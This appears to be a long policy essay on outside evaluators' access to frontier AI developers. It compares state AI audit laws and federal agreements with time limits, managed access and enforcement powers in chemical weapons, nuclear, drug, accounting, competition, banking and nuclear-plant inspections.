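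Nothing in the new chapter requires a company to hire an officially recognised auditing organisation or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An officially recognised auditor could therefore still have no right of access to a developer such as OpenAI.

The law gives companies a modest incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the court may consider an audit that met the recognised standards, though the audit won't decide the case. Under an earlier draft, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified system took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason both to seek certification and to find an undemanding certifier. Lawmakers were right to drop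 this presumption while nobody had settled how thorough such an assessment must be.

SB 813 could still affect access time. When the agency writes its criteria, it must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It could adopt a condition like AEF-1's, which requires sufficient technical access, or refuse to recognise auditors who sign off after a few days. Such criteria would bind the auditors, but a developer that disliked them could hire an auditor the agency doesn't recognise, or none at all.

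The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" audit, which examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must keep their evidence for ten years. They may not seek a job with the company during the audit, check their own earlier work, or assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant post at the company in the previous 12 months.

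The most useful provision for time-limited access requires auditors to describe the limitations of the audit in their report, including anything within its scope that they didn't assess and "any material gaps" in the evidence, systems or access available. An auditor who had three days in a reading room and left three-quarters of the pages unread would have to report that. Accountants licensed in California may instead follow their profession's reporting rules if their report covers the required subjects.

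However, the auditor gives this report to the company, which already knows how much access it allowed, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it. Illinois requires developers to publish the audit report but doesn't require the auditor to list gaps in access. If a state required both publication and a list of gaps, the public could see when an auditor had run out of time, even if the state set no minimum access time.

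### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like Illinois, New York will require developers to report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it won't require them to involve any. The act caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

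According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original Act would have let the attorney general read a developer's unredacted safety protocol. New York gave up this access during the final negotiations. In the final version, a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the law and receives developers' reports.

That office can make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it could perhaps ask developers when each evaluator's access began and ended. A requirement to admit auditors would probably need a new law. New York state senator Andrew Gounardes has introduced a bill to add third-party verification to the Act. The bill defines a verifier as someone the developer engages to check compliance with the developer's own framework, so companies would still choose who examines them.

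### Federal agreements

The federal government has relied on developers' cooperation. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the body now called CAISI access to major new models before and after their public release. The announcement of these agreements included no minimum number of days of access. CAISI later had about a week each with Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Because the arrangements are voluntary, a developer can offer less time for the next model, or none. Anthropic, for example, didn't let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.

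A June 2026 White House directive also concerns early government access to certain models. Government testing can be valuable, particularly when it draws on classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks that private evaluators lack. But early access for officials doesn't by itself give METR or Apollo any access, or make the officials' findings public.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which OpenAI signed, is also voluntary. OpenAI has linked its agreements with outside assessors to the accord, so a voluntary accord can help evaluators get access, but it can't guarantee that they keep it. If OpenAI ended Transluce's pilot after two weeks, Transluce would have to rely on its own contract.

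Illinois lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of SB 315 if the state has designated that document as a substitute. The document must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so a purely voluntary accord would not qualify. A developer that chooses the substitute and then breaks the federal standard also violates SB 315. Federal guidance that included a minimum access period could therefore become enforceable in Illinois against the developers that chose it, even if no federal agency could enforce it.

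### Objections to mandatory audits

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 as premature. According to a hearing summary from Citizen Portal, its representative, Laura Bennett, argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards and a professional framework for judging auditors. She said a register without clear standards would encourage audits of uneven quality and "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition urged a yes vote at the same hearing, testifying that businesses could not work without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI.

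The Chamber has a point, and it applies more strongly to Illinois, where companies must undergo the audits. Financial auditors have long had rules about what to examine and how much evidence is enough. Auditors of frontier AI have barely begun to write theirs, so two competent firms could reach different conclusions about the same developer. But waiting for complete standards before requiring audits could mean waiting indefinitely, because auditors learn what to ask for partly by doing the work. Illinois allowed about 18 months between the signing of SB 315 and the first audits. California gave its agency until 2028 to develop criteria and delayed compulsory registration until 2029, which is a reasonable response to the Chamber's concern.

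The lack of standards is also a better argument for a minimum access period than against one. If nobody can yet define a thorough audit, a minimum period at least prevents the most obviously superficial ones, because people can agree that three days are too few far more easily than they can agree on every test an auditor should run.

Developers' second worry is that auditors will leak their secrets. During the debate over SB 315, lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications, the audit's content and the protection of proprietary information. According to the Daily Herald, these amendments addressed concerns from several parties, including Anthropic. The resulting safeguards are strong, and a company that can keep every document on its premises and forbid copying has much less reason to withhold any. It should also accept that auditors working under these restrictions need more time.

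Audits could also be duplicated if each state eventually requires its own. A developer might have to explain the same monitoring system to three teams in a year, and the few qualified auditors would spend much of their time repeating one another's work. SB 813 directs California's agency to limit this duplication by accepting, where practicable, reports prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. One long audit accepted by several states would take less of a developer's staff time than three short ones, and would let auditors examine the company in much more depth.

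## Arms inspections with fixed time limits

The Illinois law gives auditors a right to see records but does not set how long they may spend on them. Some arms control agreements set deadlines in hours. A treaty on chemical weapons and a protocol on nuclear inspections both let inspectors enter a site at short notice. A temporary 2021 understanding between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, only kept monitoring equipment running for a few months. Its expiry led to gaps in the monitoring record that inspectors have never been able to fill.

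### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

A country that has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member country where it suspects a violation. The inspectors come from the Convention's own organisation, and none may be a national of either country. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of an annex to the Convention, sets out the procedure. The annex is as legally binding as the main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*.

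Most of the deadlines run from the moment the team arrives at the point of entry, such as an airport.

| Time | What happens | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The inspected country learns which site the team will visit | A long clean-up before the team lands |
| By hour 12 after arrival | The country starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Unrecorded removal of evidence |
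| By hour 24 | The country accepts the requested boundary of the site or proposes another | Stalling at the airport |
| By hour 36 | The team reaches the boundary and takes over the monitoring of exits | Prolonged reliance on the country's own records |
| By hour 108 | The team gets access to the site | Endless negotiation over access |
| After up to 84 hours of inspection | The team leaves, unless the country agrees to an extension | A search with no end |

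If the country got the minimum notice and used every hour it was allowed, 120 hours would pass between the notice and the inspectors' entry. Someone could remove a lot of evidence in five days, so monitoring the exits matters as much as short notice, but the monitoring has gaps. The country doesn't have to record departing vehicles until 12 hours after the team lands, which is at least 24 hours after it learned the location. It may then keep that record itself for up to another 24 hours.

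Once the inspectors reach the boundary, they can photograph and film the traffic and inspect departing vehicles, but they can't search people or private cars. A scientist could therefore drive away with a notebook, but it would be much harder to remove a reactor vessel or every trace of the chemicals it had contained. The inspectors can also take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water at the boundary while they wait to enter.

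The country can delay access by disputing the boundary. Its alternative must include the whole requested area, so it can't leave out a suspicious building, but a wider boundary keeps the inspectors further away while they wait. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team arrives at the site, the country's boundary becomes final. At that point, at most 108 hours after the team landed, the country must still let the inspectors into the requested area. Access is much faster at most sites that a country has already declared. The team must reach the boundary within 24 hours and the briefing can last at most three hours, so the inspectors should be inside within 27 hours.

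These delays don't use up the 84 hours, which cover the inspection itself. An AI evaluator working towards a release date usually has no such protection, and the European Union's code doesn't make clear when its twenty business days begin. The Convention avoids both problems by starting each deadline at an event both sides can observe, such as the team's arrival.

The 84-hour limit protects the inspected country from inspectors who might otherwise stay until they found something. It also lets a guilty country easily end an awkward inspection by refusing an extension. But the inspectors' report must assess how much access and cooperation they received and how far this let them do their job. The country may ask them to leave confidential information out of the final report, and the inspectors' organisation decides whether to do so. When outside auditors examine OpenAI or Anthropic, the company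 usually makes that decision.

Eighty-four hours is three and a half days, not much more than UK AISI had to test Claude Opus 4.6. But a challenge inspection investigates a specific suspicion at a specific site, and a chemical sample can settle much of it. An AI evaluator often has to find out what a model might do in situations nobody has tried yet, so the inspection limit doesn't show that a few days are enough for AI evaluations in general.

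### How managed access protects secrets

Managed access lets inspectors answer their question while protecting the site's secrets. A suspected chemical weapons site may be a military base or a commercial factory with many legitimate secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected country can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, so that inspectors don't learn the recipe for an unrelated product. In exceptional cases, it can allow only individual inspectors into part of the site.

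In return, the country must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The country may not use these protections to conceal a breach of the treaty. The inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable and may not keep irrelevant material.

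One technique, random selective access, lets inspectors choose which buildings to enter but limits how many. Suppose a site has 40 similar buildings and the inspectors may enter 10. If one building contains evidence of a weapons programme, they have a 25% chance of choosing it. If four do, the chance of entering at least one of them is about 70%. With access to 20 buildings, that chance rises to about 95%. The inspectors therefore have a good chance of detecting a large programme while seeing only a fraction of the site, but they could easily miss a small one.

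The technique depends on the inspectors choosing what to examine. On METR's first visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI selected the initial 80 or so transcripts. METR would have learned more about what was typical from a random sample of the same size, and OpenAI could have kept just as many of its other records private.

### The record of challenge inspections

Apparently no government had used this procedure by 2020, 23 years after the Convention took effect. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory". He was writing about the April 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, which killed about 43 people and injured more than 500. Other governments had made public accusations under the treaty without requesting a challenge inspection to settle them.

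A government may have good reasons not to request an inspection. The request has to explain why it suspects a violation and include appropriate supporting information, which could expose a spy or a surveillance method. If the inspectors find nothing, the requesting government will look foolish, and the accused country may be tempted to retaliate with its own request.

The procedure may have deterred violations, but nobody can tell from the absence of inspections. Some officials and analysts have feared that an unused power will lose its deterrent effect. The deadlines in the table are therefore good evidence of what governments were willing to sign, but very weak evidence of what a government under suspicion would do at hour 108. The European Commission's power to evaluate AI models is also untested, though it is far newer.

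### Complementary access to nuclear sites

The IAEA regularly inspects nuclear facilities that countries have declared to it. These inspections are not well suited to finding secret facilities, so many countries have signed an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider rights. One of these rights, complementary access, lets inspectors visit other places to check for undeclared nuclear material or to resolve a question about a country's declarations.

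The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* gives two notice periods. The IAEA must normally notify the government at least 24 hours before it inspects a location of its choice. The minimum is two hours for certain inspections of declared facilities, when inspectors already on a site for another purpose ask to see a different building there. This leaves staff little time to empty a room. As with challenge inspections, a country can ask for managed access, for instance to protect commercial secrets, provided the inspectors can still do their work.

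An evaluator who works inside an AI company similarly benefits from being close to the evidence. But none of the published arrangements with Anthropic or OpenAI is known to set a deadline for answering requests, so an embedded evaluator could wait a week for a file that is technically available in minutes.

Complementary access also shows how an agreement between governments can apply to a company that never signed it. Under a US statute reproduced by Counsel Stack, inspectors may enter a location only after the government has given written notice to the location's owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge. The government must deliver the notice as soon as possible after hearing from the IAEA, or post it at the location if it can't be delivered. The company may therefore get less warning than the government did. An AI treaty could work the same way, but it would need a national law to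 apply it to companies.

### The 2021 understanding with Iran

Iran had been applying an Additional Protocol provisionally and had accepted further monitoring under a 2015 nuclear agreement. The United States withdrew from that agreement in 2018, and Iran stopped honouring its commitments in stages from 2019. In February 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would end its "voluntary transparency measures" on the 23rd, as a new Iranian law required. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), Director General Rafael Grossi had already warned that the agency might never recover the knowledge it needed to resume its work.

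Grossi also objected that one of the measures was a legal obligation, not a voluntary one, and that Iran could neither suspend it nor change it on its own. Iran stopped applying it anyway, and the IAEA had no way to make Iran comply.

On 21 February, Iran and the IAEA reached a temporary understanding that the agency would continue its "necessary verification and monitoring activities" for up to three months. The Arms Control Association, a US policy group, noted that the annex listing these activities was not public. The IAEA's cameras and instruments kept recording, but the agency couldn't see the recordings. Iran was to hand them over at an unspecified later date, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021).

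This was a sensible way to give diplomacy more time. Iran could say that it had stopped giving inspectors the information, and the IAEA could hope to reconstruct the missing months once the politics improved. It worked only as long as the equipment ran without interruption and Iran preserved every recording.

The three months ended on 24 May, and that day Grossi and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation agreed to continue recording and storing the data until 24 June. In a letter four days later, however, Iran wrote that the understanding had expired and that it had decided against an extension, although it would keep the existing recordings for up to a month. On 17 June, Grossi asked what would happen after the 24th. Iran didn't reply, and the arrangement lapsed.

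Iran informally indicated that the cameras were still running. According to the United States Institute of Peace, Iran's ambassador called keeping the recordings a "political decision", which implied that Iran could reverse it at any time.

Extensions that require agreement have the same weakness in AI audits, such as METR's eight-week investigation of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. A company could stop such an audit without terminating it by leaving a request for more time unanswered until the agreed period ran out.

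### Why later access could not restore the record

The IAEA's standard practice is to service monitoring equipment at least every three months if the equipment doesn't regularly send data back to headquarters. Inspectors in Iran had last replaced the storage in late May, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*, so the next service was due by around 24 August. The agency asked for access in the last days of August, but by 7 September it had not been able to service the equipment.

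On 23 June, one day before the lapse, there was an incident at a workshop in Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran removed four of the IAEA's cameras from the workshop. When inspectors saw the cameras on 4 September, one was destroyed and another badly damaged. They recovered the storage from three of them, according to the IAEA, but the recordings from the destroyed camera were missing. Later that month, Iran refused to let the agency into the workshop, which the IAEA considered contrary to a further joint statement meant to keep the monitoring going. In June 2022, Iran removed all the equipment the agency had installed under the 2015 agreement.

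Inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record that connects one verified count to the next. This record matters because inspectors can usually count only what a country shows them. If they have watched a factory continuously, they also know how much it has produced and can work out whether anything is missing.

Iran's heavy water, a material used in some nuclear reactors, illustrates the difference. On 15 February 2021, the IAEA verified that Iran had 131.4 tonnes of it. The agency also knew how much Iran had made, used and exported since the previous report. After monitoring stopped, satellite images could show that the production plant was operating, but not how much it produced. Iran had said the plant could make up to 20 tonnes a year, so after one unobserved year the country could have had as much as 151.4 tonnes.

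Suppose inspectors had then returned and measured 140 tonnes in the storage tanks. That might have been all there was, or the plant might have run at full capacity and Iran might have moved 11.4 tonnes elsewhere. New cameras would have recorded everything from that day on, but they couldn't have shown which had happened, so the uncertainty would have remained in every later estimate.

The same applies to centrifuges, but the consequences are more serious because a country could use uncounted ones to equip a secret enrichment plant. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency has lost, and can't restore, continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, two of their main components, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

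After the understanding ended, Iran still had a basic inspection agreement under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors continued to visit its enrichment plants for another four years and were at the Fordow plant as late as 10 June 2025, so the IAEA could still verify how much enriched uranium Iran had, even after losing track of the machines that could make more. Access under the permanent treaty lasted longer than the access Iran had to renew every few months, although it too eventually stopped.

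### The position at the end of 2026

On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency replied the same day that it would inspect the plant on 13 June, but Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities that morning. The United States joined the attacks, which continued until 24 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

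Inspectors have still not seen the Isfahan plant. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A second war began in February 2026, and the heavy fighting died down in April. In September, the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council and inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant, but they have had no access to Iran's other key facilities, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026).

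The most urgent problem is that the IAEA can't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of Iranian uranium enriched to up to 60%, not far below the 90% needed for a bomb. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that in November IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi could not conclude that all of Iran's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. He proposed "gradual measures" towards a return to monitoring, but Iran ruled out regular inspections under present circumstances.

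Iran blames the attacks for the loss of continuity. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the IAEA's board that the loss "has a cause", Mehr News Agency reports in *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. He has a point about the enriched uranium, which inspectors were checking until the bombing started. But the attacks can't explain the loss of the centrifuge and heavy water records, which began when Iran removed the monitoring equipment three years earlier.

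The missing uranium may also be easier to account for than the centrifuges. The IAEA has a reliable figure of 440.9 kg from June 2025, which inspectors can check if Iran lets them weigh the material. They have no equally recent figure for the centrifuges. An interruption does less permanent damage if inspectors finished a good count just before it.

### Differences between weapons sites and AI companies

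Governments accept arms inspections partly because other governments accept them too. A country that lets in chemical weapons inspectors gains the right to request inspections elsewhere, whereas a developer that admits METR gains no right to have METR examine its competitors. But a company is much easier to compel than a country. A regulator can fine a company that obstructs an inspection, and a court can order it to open its files, while nobody has had that kind of power over Iran. The main obstacle to compelling a developer is that, with few exceptions, legislators haven't given private evaluators or their own governments the right to enter.

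The other difference is that guards can watch the gates of a chemical plant, but a company can copy a model to a computer in another country without anything passing through a gate. Copying leaves the original in place, so an auditor loses no evidence unless files are also deleted or altered. OpenAI, for instance, had erased some of the agents' messages more than three weeks before METR's investigation began. In an AI investigation, the equivalent of watching the gates is preserving the relevant records before the investigators arrive.

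This should be easier than securing a factory. A developer can copy its logs without interrupting its work, and the copies don't deteriorate while investigators negotiate access. If the logs are complete, investigators who return three months later can still examine what happened in between. But the delay could be as harmful as the one in Iran if the developer deletes its logs after 60 days or never recorded the relevant activity.

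Managed access is harder to apply to AI audits. Evaluators can test a model without seeing its weights, much as an inspector can examine a room in which one machine is covered. But auditors may also need to see information the developer wants to keep secret, such as training data, whereas chemical weapons inspectors don't need the recipe for a legitimate product.

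## Inspection powers in medicines, company audits, competition, banking and nuclear power

An arms inspector has little leverage over a government that stops cooperating, but a domestic regulator can usually fine an uncooperative company or take away something it needs, such as a licence or a stock market listing. Regulators in medicines, company audits, competition law, banking and nuclear power mostly decide for themselves when an inspection is finished, and rarely work to a fixed number of days. The law penalises companies that obstruct them.

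### Medicines

US law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to inspect drug factories at reasonable times, within reasonable limits and in a reasonable manner, but it doesn't define "reasonable". In its guidance on obstruction, *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024), FDA maintains that it may do whatever is reasonably necessary to achieve the objective of an inspection. Inspectors who find a serious problem on their planned last day can therefore stay longer.

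In July 2012, Congress passed a law that treats a factory's drugs as "adulterated" if the owner or operator delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in. The rule applies even if the drugs are not contaminated or badly made. It gives companies a strong reason to cooperate, because selling adulterated drugs across state lines is illegal and they could lose the income from everything the factory makes. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in August 2017.

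Without such a rule, a company that expected a disastrous inspection might prefer to keep the inspectors out and pay a fine. The rule can make the consequences of refusing as severe as those of the worst possible finding. In Illinois, by contrast, a developer that skips its required audit risks a penalty of at most $1 million for the first violation.

The guidance gives examples of each kind of obstruction and of explanations the agency might accept. The categories overlap, and the guidance isn't legally binding.

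| Behaviour | Examples | Explanations the FDA might accept |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Rejecting a start date without a reason; leaving an inspector in a conference room without documents or staff; producing records late | The factory will not be running on the proposed date; the records are off site, very numerous or in another language |
| Denial | Turning an inspector away; sending staff home and claiming that nothing is in production | The right staff are not immediately available for a surprise visit; the site is closed for scheduled maintenance |
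| Limitation | Halting production during the visit; making an inspector leave early; unreasonable redaction; preventing photographs or samples | The inspector lacks required safety training; photography would damage the product |
| Refusal | Leaving a door locked; not answering the inspector's calls while staff are at work | No examples given |

Several of these examples resemble problems AI evaluators face. A factory limits an inspection if it lets inspectors watch production for only an unreasonably short time, or gives them a locked spreadsheet they can't search or sort. METR's investigators had similar trouble at OpenAI, which said the complete data they wanted would take much longer to assemble. The FDA might accept that explanation, since the guidance allows extra time for large volumes of records. But it would expect the company to agree on a reasonable date for producing them, whereas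 OpenAI never had to produce the full data.

An FDA inspector may read trade secrets, and other laws restrict what the agency can then disclose. The company therefore can't redact a relevant page merely because it would interest a competitor. It can redact records that are outside the agency's authority, including financial data, prices and much research data.

The FDA described an early case in a July 2013 warning letter to Wockhardt, an Indian drug maker. Its inspectors had found torn-up raw data in a waste area at the company's Waluj plant. They asked a manager for the records, but the papers they received did not include the data they had seen. They went back and found that someone had moved the missing records to a different bag. The figures in those records differed from the official ones for batches of insulin. The FDA had already placed the plant on an import alert in May, which allowed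 officials to stop its drugs at the border without testing them. However, the agency also objected to how the plant made and tested its drugs, so the case doesn't show how the agency would treat a factory whose only fault was delay.

The FDA may be reluctant to use the rule because it is so severe. If a factory is the main source of a cancer drug, treating its whole output as adulterated could harm more patients than the obstruction did. The agency sometimes exempts medicines in short supply from import bans for this reason. An AI regulator might hesitate in the same way before blocking a model that hospitals or power companies depended on. A ban would be much easier to impose before release, when nobody depended on the model yet.

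### Company audits

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. More than 50 foreign jurisdictions comply with its inspections, according to The National Law Review. China was the notable exception. In December 2021, the PCAOB determined that the position taken by authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong prevented it from fully inspecting firms there.

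Congress had prepared for this with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. If, for three consecutive years, a listed company used an auditor that the PCAOB couldn't fully inspect, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, had to ban trading in its shares. Davis Polk, a law firm, reported that the PCAOB's determination affected 15 accounting firms with more than 160 listed clients, together worth about $1.5 trillion. Trading bans could have begun in 2024.

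The PCAOB and the Chinese authorities reached an agreement on 26 August 2022. According to Vedder Price's *PCAOB Issues New HFCA Act Determination Report*, the agreement provided that the PCAOB alone would choose which firms to inspect. Its inspectors would see complete audit papers and could interview the auditors directly and take testimony from them. These terms addressed three obvious ways to weaken an inspection: offering inspectors the best firm, removing pages, and answering every question through an official.

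The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, called the agreement only a first step that the board would have to test (PCAOB, 2022). The board then sent 32 staff to Hong Kong to inspect two firms, according to Winston & Strawn's *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China-Based Companies*. They worked on site between September and November. On 15 December, the board concluded that it had obtained complete access for the first time and withdrew its earlier determination.

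PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) credits the Act with giving the board the leverage it needed. The board has an interest in praising a law that strengthened it, but the timing supports the claim. China first allowed complete access less than two years before trading bans could have begun.

Once the inspectors had access, they found many deficiencies. In its first reports, published in May 2023, the PCAOB found serious faults in all four audits it reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC in Hong Kong. In November 2023, it fined three Chinese and Hong Kong firms a total of $7.9 million. The board did not find in 2023 or 2024 that China had again blocked its inspections.

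Late in December 2022, Congress also cut the period before a trading ban from three years to two. The PCAOB reconsiders China's position every year, so China has to keep allowing inspections to avoid the threat of a ban. Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* notes that the PCAOB's December decision did not permanently remove the risk of delisting.

The main objection to this sanction is that it punishes the wrong people. A Chinese company could lose its US listing because its government had blocked an inspection of its auditor, and its shareholders would suffer even if its accounts were accurate. But the PCAOB had no direct power over the Chinese government, and the threat of trading bans gave that government a reason to allow inspections. An AI regulator wouldn't usually need such an indirect method, because the developer that controls access also sells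 the model.

Even the shorter two-year period would be far too long for frontier AI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 5.5 ten months later. A developer that refused access to a model could have replaced it long before any ban took effect.

### Competition inspections and the E.ON seal

When the European Commission investigates companies suspected of fixing prices or dividing up markets, its officials may arrive unannounced and search company premises. Because a search can take more than a day, they may seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires, as BANNING's *European court upholds fine for E.On for seal breach during dawn raid* explains.

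In May 2006, officials inspected the Munich offices of E.ON Energie, a German energy company. At the end of the first day, they put the documents they wanted to study in a room, locked the door and placed a seal across it. The seal was a plastic sticker that doesn't tear when removed but permanently displays the word "VOID". The next morning, "VOID" was visible. There were also traces of glue around the edges, possibly because somebody had tried to stick the seal back on, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fine of € 38 million (US$ 51 million) for Procedural Breach*. Courthouse News' *German Utility Must Pay $47.5M for Tampering* reports that the officials had taken the key to the room without knowing that 20 master keys could also open it.

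The Commission fined E.ON Energie €38 million in January 2008, its first fine for a broken seal. E.ON appealed, suggesting that vibrations or an aggressive cleaning product could have caused the marks on the seal (Mondaq's *Court of Justice of the European Union upholds EUR 38 million fines*). The EU's General Court rejected the appeal in 2010. It accepted that the company had been at least negligent and held that it should have taken every necessary measure to protect the seal (Agence Europe's *E.ON fine for breaking seal upheld*, 2010).

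The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, dismissed E.ON's further appeal in November 2012 (*E.ON Energie AG v Commission*). It held that once the Commission had good evidence of a broken seal, E.ON needed evidence of its own to challenge it. The judges reasoned that the Commission couldn't use seals at all if a company could escape a fine just by suggesting that one might have been defective. They also accepted that breaking a seal is a serious offence in itself, so the Commission didn't have to show that any document was missing. This matters because it is hard to prove what was in a document that has disappeared.

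E.ON Energie's €38 million fine for a broken seal was 0.14% of its annual turnover of about €27 billion. The maximum fine is 1% of turnover for a broken seal, or about €270 million for this company, and 10% for taking part in a cartel, or about €2.7 billion. A company of this size that feared the maximum cartel fine would save money on average by destroying the evidence if this cut the chance of that fine by more than ten percentage points, even if it was certain to pay the maximum for the broken seal. If the fine for the seal were €38 million, the threshold would be only 1.4 percentage points.

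This calculation somewhat exaggerates the temptation, because few cartel fines reach the maximum and the Commission can increase them if a company obstructs its investigation. But the difference between the two maximums is still a weakness. The AI Act avoids it for general-purpose models by setting the same maximum fine for refusing the Commission access as for breaking the main rules.

A seal lets inspectors leave without losing control of the evidence, and AI auditors could use something similar. A developer could copy its logs at the start of an investigation and give the auditor a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the copied files. If anyone later changed a file, a newly computed hash would no longer match the original. METR's investigators could then have left OpenAI's offices for a week and checked on their return whether the files had changed. Like a plastic seal, a hash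 can reveal tampering but can't prevent it, nor can it reveal records the developer deleted before making the copy.

### Resident examiners in banks

Government examiners monitor the largest US banks throughout the year, many of them from offices at the banks. They work for agencies such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve. By statute, an OCC examiner may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank". A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away over a finding it dislikes.

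Federal law generally requires a full on-site examination of each insured bank at least once every 12 months. The interval can be 18 months for a well-run bank with less than $3 billion in assets. At the largest banks, resident examiners divide the work into a series of smaller examinations over the year. The law sets how often examiners must complete their work but lets them decide how many days they need. Illinois's AI audits will also have a fixed frequency, but the developer will largely control how much time the auditors get.

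Corruptly obstructing a bank examination is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Regulators can also fine a bank, order it to change its practices, and remove executives. Even when regulators don't use these powers, bank employees know that ignoring an examiner's request could have serious consequences.

Examiners who spend years at one bank may come to see it as its managers do. The Federal Reserve and the OCC have therefore generally moved the lead examiner at a large bank after about five years. Senior examiners also can't take a job at a bank they recently supervised until a year after they leave their agency. The drawback of rotation is that a new lead examiner may need months to understand a bank with hundreds of subsidiaries.

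These rules don't fully solve the problem. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, to review its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff were often too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Its supervisors had access and legal power, and had noticed many of the weaknesses, but they hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

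### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Its regulations closely resemble the promise Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026. A plant must give resident inspectors immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and met the rules for security, radiation protection and personal safety. The plant must also provide them with rent-free office space on request.

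The rules also bar plant staff from warning colleagues that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. This helps inspectors see how the plant normally operates, for instance by walking into a control room at night without notice. Evaluators inside an AI company could make similar checks, such as reviewing a monitoring system's alerts on a day they choose. This would be much harder for Apollo, which depends on OpenAI for its data and can speak freely only to staff on an approved list.

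Resident inspectors work at the plant all year, and specialist teams visit to examine areas like engineering or emergency planning. The NRC assesses each plant's overall performance every year. It has limited a resident inspector's time at one plant to seven years, longer than the usual limit for lead examiners at large banks. This may be reasonable because a reactor changes much less from year to year than a bank's investments do. The limit at an AI company could probably be shorter than either, because the systems change so quickly that a new evaluator would have less history to learn.

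The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a plant's operator and, in the worst case, suspend or revoke its licence. The operator can't run the reactor without a licence, so it has little to gain from keeping an inspector out.

### Whether embedded evaluators are like bank examiners

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, since regulators' "supervisors" sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. According to Clubic, Anthropic later explained the comparison by arguing that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators place examiners inside to notice dangerous risk-taking in time. The same reasoning applies to an AI company, because an outsider who tests a finished model can't see which warnings the staff ignored while training it.

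Like resident examiners, METR's evaluators at Anthropic work inside the company, so they may notice gradual changes that a visitor would miss, such as a safety team losing staff.

METR's terms are in one respect better for the public than a bank examiner's, because METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Bank examination reports are normally confidential, and a bank may not publish its own rating. METR needs the freedom to publish more than an examiner does, because publicity is its main way of getting a company to act.

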